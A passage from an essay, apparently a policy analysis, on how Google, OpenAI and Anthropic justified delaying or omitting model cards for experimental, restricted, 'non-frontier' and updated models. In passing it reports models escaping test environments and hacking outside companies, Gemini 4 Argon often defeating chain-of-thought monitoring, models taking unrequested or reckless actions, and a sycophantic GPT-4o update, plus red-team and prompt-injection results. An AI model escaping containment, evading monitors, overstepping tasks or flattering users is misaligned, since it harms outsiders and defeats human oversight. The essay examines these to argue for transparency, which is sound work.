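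It is less clear whether Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests by launch. Bankston suggested that Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model" or had a new policy of holding back results until all its users had the model. The second explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because free users had been able to use the model since 29 March.

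There is some evidence for the first explanation. Google told Fortune that it had run "development" and "assurance" evaluations before launch, and in the May card it lists these separately from the tests under its safety framework. It also wrote there that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. Under its policy of testing at intervals, Google could have launched the new model before testing it for dangerous capabilities. But the card has no dates for the tests, so Google may have run them before 25 March and not written them up.

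Either way, Google did not stick to its reason for long. If a model card had to wait until the model was finished, it was due in June, but Google published one on 16 April. The model was still a preview then and, according to a later Google footnote, was the same one Doshi had called experimental two weeks earlier.

### Models that never leave the experimental stage

A model released as experimental may never get a model card. Gemini 2.0 Pro reached users of the Gemini app in February 2025, and Abner Li of 9to5Google noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it there the following month. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro on its index of model cards, and a footnote there explains that it released the model only as an experimental one.

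If a model card is due only at general availability, Google never had to publish one for this model. Under that rule, a developer could keep a model in a consumer app indefinitely, replace it with the next experimental version and never document any of them. In this case the public probably lost little, because the model was in the app for about a month and Google later published some of its dangerous-capability scores for comparison, in the charts of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. By then, though, users of the app had already moved to another model.

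The record for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model from the same generation, is less clear. Google DeepMind's index dates its model card to 15 April 2025, one day before the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, and the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite card to 10 April. Both may be the dates of updates to older cards. If they are the original publication dates, Google published three missing cards within a week, just after reporters had begun asking about the most significant one, and the models' progress towards general availability would not explain the timing well.

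### Later previews had cards

Google soon stopped treating the preview stage as a reason to delay model cards. When it released the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, still as a preview, it told developers that it had also updated the model card, which is dated three days after the date in the model's name. Google also pointed readers to an updated card when it released a preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash that spring.

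The best comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each took over as Google's most capable model. Both came out as previews, and their cards very probably came out on launch day. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives a single date, November 2025, for both the card and the model's release. The index dates the card to 18 November, so it appeared no later than that. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the index date is 19 February 2026, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) was published that month, with test results "as of February 2026". Neither card gives the day of the model's release, so a gap of a few days is possible, but there is no sign of another three-week wait.

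Google also reported dangerous-capability results for both models, which it had not done in the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ran a full evaluation under its framework and found that the model had improved at cybersecurity and again reached the alert threshold, but not the dangerous level. On a set of AI research tasks, the model scored 1.27 times as well as a human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could evidently test a preview and publish the results around the time of release, even though the models were still likely to change.

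The comparison seems fair even though Google released the later models as previews and the March 2025 model as an experiment. Google had applied both labels to the March model within a few weeks, all three models were open to the public, and each was Google's most advanced when it came out. The most obvious changes by November were that Google had tightened its framework in September and had received more criticism. It is hard to say which mattered more, but the new framework can't be the whole explanation, because it still didn't require publication.

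Google's current definition of external deployment also meets part of the lawmakers' first demand. Google has not fully met the other two, because its framework still has no deadline for safety reports and neither Gemini 3 card names an outside tester.

### What the label can excuse

A developer can reasonably cite a model's early stage to explain why its card is short or provisional. It can mark benchmark and content-safety figures as likely to change, leave the detailed technical report until the model is stable, and decline to promise businesses that the model will behave the same way next month. It can also name any unfinished tests and say when it expects results. Google's card of 16 April, which noted that the dangerous-capability report was coming, would have been defensible for a preview if Google had published it on 25 March.

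An experimental or preview label is a poor reason to publish no model card once anyone can sign up, because the risks of a public model depend on what it can do and who can use it. For example, a model that can help with cyberattacks is just as useful to an attacker if its developer plans to improve its function calling later. The label is an even weaker reason to withhold results the developer already has.

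The "experimental" or "preview" label would be a better reason to delay a model card if developers put a time limit on it, with the card due a few weeks after public release even if the model was unfinished. Gemini 2.0 Pro would then have needed a card if it had stayed in the app any longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still a preview in October 2026, so it would not have had a card by then if Google had applied its April 2025 reasoning to it.

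## Access is limited to selected users

Anyone could sign up to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google called it experimental. When a developer instead gives a model only to organizations it has chosen, it can argue that it has not released the model to the public and doesn't yet owe the public a report. The White House commitments give this argument some support, because companies promised reports only for "public" releases.

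In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited a new flagship model to selected users, mainly because the models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two of the three published a system card at the same time.

### What vetting does for safety

Vetting lowers the risk of misuse because an attacker has to get past it before using the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme for Google's restricted releases as early access for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google checks each applicant organization's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the models only for defensive work and academic research, and only their own security teams may have access. They must track employees' use of the models and may not share or resell access. These checks and rules make misuse harder to begin and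 easier to trace than with a public app.

But Fairwind has more than 650 partners by Google's count, according to Inc. Russia. These partners also get a more dangerous tool than the public would. The Free Press Journal reported that Google would give trusted defenders and its own teams its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, so that they could use its full defensive ability. An attacker would therefore gain more from taking over a partner's account than an ordinary customer's.

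Some risks don't depend on who the customers are, because a model may act outside its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one still unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Engadget's article *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a September report in The Wall Street Journal that Gemini models had also escaped a test environment and hacked three companies. These incidents began in the developers' own tests, so vetting customers would not have prevented them.

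Developers also use new models internally before outsiders can. Thousands of Google employees were already working with Argon when Google announced it. Anthropic gave staff an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published a system card. Because it was worried about damage to its internal systems, it first held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, which it had never done before.

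Vetting users also doesn't protect a model from theft. Someone who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without any background check or monitoring.

A developer can reasonably claim that a restricted release carries less risk of misuse, but not less risk of escapes, internal accidents or theft. Those could harm people who have never had access to the model, so these people have an interest in knowing how the developer tested for them.

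### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 as its most powerful model and made it available only to Fairwind partners. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such a model safely "requires a phased approach" (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google planned to collect feedback from early testers and improve the safeguards before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible", but gave no date (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*).

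Google nevertheless told the public a lot about the model that day. It published benchmark scores, including 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software engineering tasks, and a tie for first place on a test of fixing security flaws. It announced that the security firm Wiz had used Argon to find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. It outlined its safeguards against misuse, misbehavior by the model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also published a favorable safety result, a chart in which prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Argon and 8.5% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

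Google seems to have published no model card or framework report during the next 13 days. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon, il nuovo frontier model di Google* mentions only one technical document, a PDF on how Google ran its benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so Google didn't publish it with the announcement. The model card could have come out earlier, but press coverage of the announcement doesn't mention one. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Two hours later it added a post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

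The model card is 14 pages long and the safety report is 217, according to thezvi, who reviewed both. In the report, Google described "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the areas its safety framework covers. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a threshold for evading human oversight.

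The finding on oversight matters because Google had already told the public, on 30 September, that it monitored Argon's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and stopped the model when necessary. thezvi concluded from the October report that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks then suffers. Google may have told its partners about this limit privately, but the public could not read about it until two weeks after the September announcement.

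### Two restricted releases with a card

Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skills. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it to organizations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing, a program that restricts them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April and runs to about 245 pages. It was the company's first card for a model it was not making generally available.

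Anthropic said it was important to document the model "despite the lack of general access" while it developed the next generation and its safeguards. Its own policy also required some documentation. When Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The rule, as Anthropic quotes it, has no exception for restricted releases. A few pages would probably have satisfied it, and Anthropic published far more.

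Anthropic adjusted the card for the small audience. It moved its tests of ordinary conversation, such as those on political bias and users' wellbeing, to an appendix, because they mattered less for a model that few people would use. It kept the long section on the model's own behavior, which described reckless actions by early internal versions. It also described problems in its safety processes that it had found only after staff began using the model. Restricting customer access does not make these parts of the card less relevant.

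Anthropic took the same approach in June, when it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic covered both in a single card.

OpenAI's restricted release is the closest match for Argon. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which comprises three models (Sol, Terra and Luna), for a small group of partners. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has the same date and is linked from OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the card, OpenAI treated all three models as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also disclosed that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, though this was still rare.

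OpenAI promised an updated card for general availability, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July for the public launch. The interval was 13 days, the same as Argon's. The main addition to the summary was that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Much of the rest stayed the same, including the models' scores on prompt injection and health questions. OpenAI added more prompt-injection tests on 3 August.

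As with experimental releases, a developer might argue that an early card would soon be out of date. But OpenAI was still improving its safeguards during the preview, and it only had to revise the part of its card that had changed.

| Model | First users | First safety document | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | 7 April 2026, with the restricted release | None announced |
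| GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners | 26 June 2026, the same day | 9 July 2026, with an updated card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners | Apparently 13 October 2026, after 13 days | 13 October 2026 |

### Whether limited access excused the wait for Argon

Google did restrict access to Argon. The public could not sign up before 13 October, and partners had to accept strict terms. Google used the phased approach to explain why access was limited, but in the passages reporters quoted, it did not say this was also why there was no model card. That reason is inferred from the timing.

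Google's framework doesn't require it to publish results, so it broke none of its own rules by waiting to do so. It did have to assess Argon's risks before giving the model to partners. The exception for a few trusted testers would be hard to claim here, because Fairwind has hundreds of partners, they had Argon without its cyber restrictions, and Google could not rule out that the unrestricted model was approaching its cyberattack threshold.

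Google therefore probably had most of its results by 30 September, since it could hardly have finished a 217-page report within two weeks otherwise. A 14-page model card takes much less time to write and check, so Google could have published the card with the announcement and the full report later.

Google's framework is clearer about partner releases than the public promises are. The G7 code arguably covers these releases, but the White House wording does not. Google made Argon's existence, abilities and prices public on 30 September, so it could hardly have argued that the model was still confidential.

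The delay looks less like an evasion when compared with Google's other releases. Google seems to have published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their public release, and it did the same for Argon. It may follow an unwritten rule that a card is due when a model becomes public. Like waiting for an experimental stage to end, such a rule is weak because it sets no time limit. Anthropic had announced no general release of Mythos Preview, so the rule would never have required Anthropic to publish a card for the most capable model it had built.

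Google is also restricting releases more often. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October and again gave it only to selected Fairwind defenders at first. Google again said a broad release would come "as soon as possible", but gave no date.

### Telling the government first

Google and OpenAI both linked their phased releases to a US government process for examining models before release. The process stems from an executive order from early June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies it as the order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Under the order, developers may offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to a Reuters report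 carried by TechCentral. Officials say they want to identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before wide release.

The process is voluntary, but developers had reason to cooperate. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, and in response Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and told officials which partners were included. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default", saying it would keep the best tools from users and defenders who need them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

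The process can explain why a developer delays a public launch, but not why a model card is missing, because OpenAI took part and still published its card on the first day.

There is a good case for telling a government some things before, or instead of, the public. Government testers can examine the model itself rather than rely on the developer's account, and they may know of threats that the developer doesn't. They can also act on what they find and receive details that would help attackers if published. The Seoul commitments allow this through their exception for information that would increase risk.

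That provision covers sensitive details. A developer can give officials a working attack method in confidence and still tell the public which thresholds its model is near and what safeguards it has. Google's October report contained such findings, which Google evidently judged safe to publish.

Confidential access also leaves out most of the people who could use the information. Within days of the launch of Mythos Preview, senior US financial officials held a special meeting with the heads of major banks about its implications for cybersecurity, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Banks outside that meeting, or outside the United States, could read the system card. If Anthropic had briefed only the government, those banks would have depended on what officials chose to share.

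Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to replace voluntary oversight that developers control with independent, structured checks before deployment. The US process moves a little in that direction by bringing in an outside examiner, but it is still voluntary, and it doesn't require anyone to publish what officials find. If the findings aren't published, outside researchers can't check them, and the public can't tell whether officials found a problem or whether the developer fixed it.

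## The model is not at the frontier

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to every developer using its API, which lets other companies build its models into their software. It didn't call the model experimental or restrict it to partners. But it published no system card, although one typically accompanies its releases, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

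This reason lasts longer than the ones Google relied on, which stop applying if an experimental model becomes a finished product or a restricted one opens to the public. A model that trails the frontier at launch only falls further behind, so if the reason is valid, the developer never has to publish a card. TechCrunch concluded that OpenAI seemed to have no plans to publish one.

### What OpenAI released

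OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano together. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, contains long tables of benchmark scores and comments from customers such as Thomson Reuters, but no safety results. OpenAI claimed that the models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board" and were considerably better at powering agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

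In the same post, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API. It said GPT-4.1 matched or beat the older model on many important capabilities at a much lower cost. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice therefore moved from a model with a full system card to one without.

OpenAI at first kept GPT-4.1 out of ChatGPT, where GPT-4o already had many of the same improvements. It added the model about a month later, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* describes. GPT-4.1 then stayed in the app for about nine months, until 13 February 2026, the retirement date in OpenAI's release notes. Any argument that only software developers would use the model, and could test it themselves, therefore held for only a few weeks.

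### Which frontier

"Frontier" can mean the developer's own best model, the best model anyone has released, or a set amount of training computation. OpenAI's launch scores help apply the first definition, because they compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
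|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |

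GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science, so it was not OpenAI's best model overall. But it beat everything else in the table at repairing software. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they wouldn't run on its systems, and counting them all as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%, which is still the highest. Its lead lasted only days, until OpenAI released two newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On launch day, though, GPT-4.1 was at OpenAI's frontier in software repair, while it was below the frontier in most other skills.

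GPT-4.1 was further behind rival companies' models. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, reportedly scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and that OpenAI had left it out of the comparison. Google had reported 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before GPT-4.1's release. heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here* also put the model behind Google's and Anthropic's on benchmarks for coding, the skill OpenAI was advertising. OpenAI did claim a record 72.0% for answering questions about long videos without subtitles, but that one result doesn't make GPT-4.1 the industry's best model.

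OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1. Developers paid $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for GPT-4.1 and $75 for GPT-4.5, which suggests that GPT-4.1 is much smaller, although price is only a rough guide to training computation. Ranking models by computation can also give a very different order from ranking them by performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best coding models on the market. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports Anthropic's statement that the model did not count as one trained with 10^26 operations, a threshold in some laws. Interconnects estimated that GPT-4.5, which was weaker at coding, had taken about ten times as much computation as GPT-4.

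Amdo's statement is accurate if "frontier" means the best model in the industry, and probably also if it is defined by a compute threshold. It is disputable only if a model counts as frontier for leading OpenAI's own models in a single skill. Google's later definition, which compares a model with the company's own models, might well have included GPT-4.1, but OpenAI never adopted it.

### The same words about GPT-4.5

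OpenAI had already used the phrase less than seven weeks earlier. In the first version of the GPT-4.5 system card, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". It explained that the model added no new frontier capabilities and did worse than OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and deep research systems on most of the company's dangerous-capability tests.

Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours "for reasons unclear". VentureBeat described the first version as a leak and reported a spokesperson's explanation that the sentence had turned out not to be accurate. That explanation is hard to interpret because the sentence also called GPT-4.5 OpenAI's largest language model and claimed that it was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, and the spokesperson may have been correcting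 either claim. OpenAI's summary page for the final card, *GPT-4.5 system card*, does not mention the frontier.

Interconnects argued that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model because it was the largest model the general public had ever been able to try. OpenAI's original statement that it was not a frontier model was about capabilities. Both descriptions could be right, which is a good reason not to use the word "frontier" to decide whether a model gets a card.

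The claim that GPT-4.5 was not at the frontier didn't keep OpenAI from publishing safety results for it. Even the version of the documentation with the disputed sentence had a full set. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o and o1 on harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), invented facts and social bias. METR had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes half the time. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their users or developers, rated this risk lower for GPT-4.5 than for o1. In hacking exercises, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school problems, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones.

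OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk overall, partly because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had described the model as below the frontier, but medium was the highest rating at which the company's rules at the time allowed release. However, OpenAI found no significant increase in risk over its existing models.

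GPT-4.1 scored only about three points below GPT-4.5 on advanced science questions and far above it on software repair. Without a system card, customers couldn't know whether OpenAI had rated the model's risks, or whether it should have had the same rating as GPT-4.5.

### One day before the new framework

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework and replaced that version the next day. The two versions treat the "not frontier" reason quite differently.

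The beta had no exemption for models below the frontier, and it covered models based on individual risks rather than overall ability. OpenAI wrote that its obligations applied when the risk rose in any one of four categories (cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy), because capabilities don't all improve at the same rate. GPT-4.1, for example, was mediocre by OpenAI's standards in mathematics but unusually good at software.

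A model could reach a medium autonomy rating by carrying out well-specified coding tasks in a simple code repository, using ordinary software and a little extra tooling. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 low on autonomy, and GPT-4.1 then beat it by more than 16 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. That jump was a good reason to run the autonomy tests again, although a benchmark score can't settle the rating and a medium rating would not have blocked the release. OpenAI has not shown whether it reran the tests.

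The version of 15 April gives OpenAI's reason more support. Later that month, reporters for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* asked OpenAI about its policy, and a spokesperson pointed them to a passage in the new text that focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards doesn't already address. The new thresholds start at High, and OpenAI said in the same document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that was true of o1, it was very probably true of GPT-4.1.

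This defense is reasonable but has two weaknesses. The passage was not in force when OpenAI released the model. It also concerns how dangerous a model is, and a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In 2025 a model below the frontier was almost certainly below High. By June 2026 OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, not just Sol, the model named in the announcement's title. A developer can therefore no longer infer that a model is safe because it has a more capable one.

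The spokesperson also cited a 2023 OpenAI post on AI governance that uses the White House wording, which covers only models above the "current industry frontier". If that means the frontier of 2023, the commitment very probably covers GPT-4.1, since it beat GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, on almost everything OpenAI measured. So OpenAI's defense holds only if the frontier moves with each release. In that case the commitment would not have required a card for GPT-4.5 either, but OpenAI wrote one.

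Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change between the two versions. In the beta, OpenAI had planned to test copies of its models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to find the worst case. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he preferred a company that drops a promise to one that keeps it on paper and ignores it. He still wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". Outsiders could fairly ask for the same clarity about GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have announced on 14 April that it no longer wrote cards for models below a certain level, and said what that level was.

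### Smaller models that did get cards

In practice, OpenAI did not limit safety documentation to frontier models. The GPT-4.5 card links to an earlier card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Days after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI published one card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which covers its tests on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 includes mini and nano versions. In it, OpenAI names the nano version as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, which it had considered too minor to document.

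OpenAI later documented some fairly specialized models. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), published in October 2025, covers two models that sort content by safety policy and includes results on jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts. GPT-5.5 Instant got its own document in May 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which includes tests on mental health conversations and medical questions.

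The closest comparison is GPT-Live, a pair of voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026. They can listen and talk at the same time and pass harder work to a stronger model. They were not at the frontier, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch and concluded that neither model, working alone, could plausibly be considered High in any category. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence.

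OpenAI gave the same reason as for GPT-4.1, but used it to skip particular tests and published the decision. Readers can see which tests are missing, why, and who decided to skip them. They can also read the results that don't depend on frontier status. For example, on difficult recordings from real users, the larger model's safety score for emotional reliance (users leaning on the model for emotional support) was 0.82, down from 0.88 for the previous voice model. OpenAI judged the drop not statistically significant.

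GPT-Live arguably needed a card more, because it was the default voice model in ChatGPT and live conversation carries risks that text doesn't. Cards for models released after April 2025 also don't prove that OpenAI thought it owed one that spring, since by the time of those releases it had faced criticism over GPT-4.1 and new laws had taken shape. But GPT-4.5 and o3-mini came out before that April, and both had cards.

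### Results that came out in other forms

About a month after the launch, OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents it as a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously. The hub collects scores for harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts and conflicting instructions. OpenAI describes it as a way to share the kind of figures that system cards give at launch, but on an ongoing basis.

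A page like this has an advantage over a card because OpenAI can add new scores when a model or a test changes. The differences between models are also large enough to matter to customers: on one test that asks for facts about people, eWeek reported rates of invented answers from 13% to 52%. But the hub contains ordinary safety tests. Even a complete row of scores for GPT-4.1 would not have shown whether the model was better at hacking or at helping with weapons, or why OpenAI released it.

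A competitor also tested the model. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the four OpenAI models tested included GPT-4.1, and the tests covered jailbreaks, invented facts, deception and the handling of conflicting instructions. A competitor's test is more independent than a developer's own card, but this one came more than four months after the model's launch, when many customers had already switched.

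### What outside testers found

SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran GPT-4.1 through a test it had built for GPT-4o. The researchers set up a chatbot as a financial adviser, with instructions that included 11 "core security directives" against problems such as leaking data or producing harmful content. Across more than 1,000 simulated cases with the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

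The researchers then added OpenAI's own advice on prompting GPT-4.1 to the existing instructions. This didn't solve the problem, and in some cases the error rate rose. They got better results only after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch, which were nearly 1,400 words long.

SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when a model looks risky. It also started the test with instructions it had written for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage. Even after a threefold increase, most attacks can still fail. The results are most useful for understanding what happens when a company swaps one model for the other and changes nothing else. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o. CyberScoop added that organizations with less technical skill were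 far more likely to carry over their old instructions.

OpenAI knew about the likely cause. In its launch post, it mentioned that early testers had found GPT-4.1 "can be more literal" and advised developers to be explicit to get good answers. The same trait makes a chatbot harder to secure because, as Jurinčić pointed out, the developer has to forbid "everything else" explicitly, which is very hard to do.

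In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported how often its models obey the company that set up a chatbot when a user tries to talk them out of their instructions. In one test, the model was a mathematics tutor told not to give away the answer. GPT-4o followed its instructions 33% of the time, o1 95% and GPT-4.5 77%. Customers had no such figures for GPT-4.1, which would have helped a bank or a shop tell whether it needed to check its instructions before switching.

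Another group of researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, a news article, reports that they concluded the model might be less aligned than its predecessor. This is weaker evidence about the model most people used, because the researchers had altered it first. It is more relevant to customers who fine-tune the model on their own data and can't be sure all of it is clean.

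None of these tests showed that GPT-4.1 could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI never claimed that the model had no faults. The failures in these tests had little to do with whether the model was at the frontier. A bank may use a model to answer its customers even if nine other models are better at mathematics.

### Putting the effort where the danger is greatest

The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that safety staff have limited time, and writing up a mid-range model takes time away from testing the next powerful one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It also said it was releasing better models more often than ever. If every release needs full testing and documentation,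 developers may do all of it badly.

This argument is persuasive about testing, because a month of biological weapons experiments is of little use on a model that knows less biology than one already on sale. But a developer has to know that the model is weaker in each dangerous area before it can skip the tests. For biology, OpenAI could have pointed to o1 and o3-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on science questions. It couldn't have pointed to stronger models as easily for software and autonomy.

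Basic tests also take less work than the argument implies. OpenAI ran automated dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.5 during training and again just before release. In the new framework, it planned to rely on such tests to keep up with frequent launches, with occasional deeper studies to check them. A developer that has automated its tests can run them on a mid-range model without taking many people off its next major model.

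Catastrophic risk is also a flawed test for deciding what to publish. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, criticizes the framework for covering only specific, named threats that are measurable, severe and new. A chatbot that stops following its instructions will never meet that standard, but OpenAI still reports such failures in its cards because customers need to know about them. That need depends on how many people use a model and for what. GPT-4.1 was likely to be widely used, because it was cheap and OpenAI was steering developers to it from two older models.

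Leaving out a model card also shifts safety work to the companies that use the model. SplxAI's specialists needed half a working day to make one chatbot safe again, and every company that switched had to do similar work or go without. OpenAI could have measured the change once and published the results for all of them.

OpenAI could have addressed most of this with a short card. The card could have listed GPT-4.1's scores on ordinary safety tests beside GPT-4o's, named the stronger models whose dangerous-capability results OpenAI was relying on, and reported new tests of autonomy and hacking skills, where GPT-4.1's coding gains made the older results less reliable. The Preparedness section of the GPT-Live card does roughly this for two weaker models in less than a page.

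## The change is only an update or a variant

A developer that calls a release an update accepts that the public should have a safety document, but argues that the earlier model's document still describes what people are using. Developers make this argument about models they have trained a little further, modes that use more computation per answer, and smaller or specialized variants of a model they have already documented.

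### When an earlier card still fits

An earlier model card is a fair guide to a new version if the new version behaves in much the same way and has no new dangerous abilities. Developers rely on this similarity even within a single release, because a model keeps changing during testing. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar earlier version, and outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google then compared the versions on automated benchmarks, found no material change in capability, and ran a few more weapons tests on the final version as a precaution. So even Google's full framework report partly describes a model slightly different from the one it released.

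When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated tests only in cybersecurity, where the March version had reached the alert threshold and a small gain could have mattered most. Developers can also reuse results for smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is the less capable model. In both cases Google named the earlier model whose results it was using, so readers could look them up.

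Safety is also a reason to let developers change models quickly. Having to write a full card before every change would delay fixes for faults that users had found.

All of this depends on the developer being right that the change is small. In April 2025 OpenAI was wrong about that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave this account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

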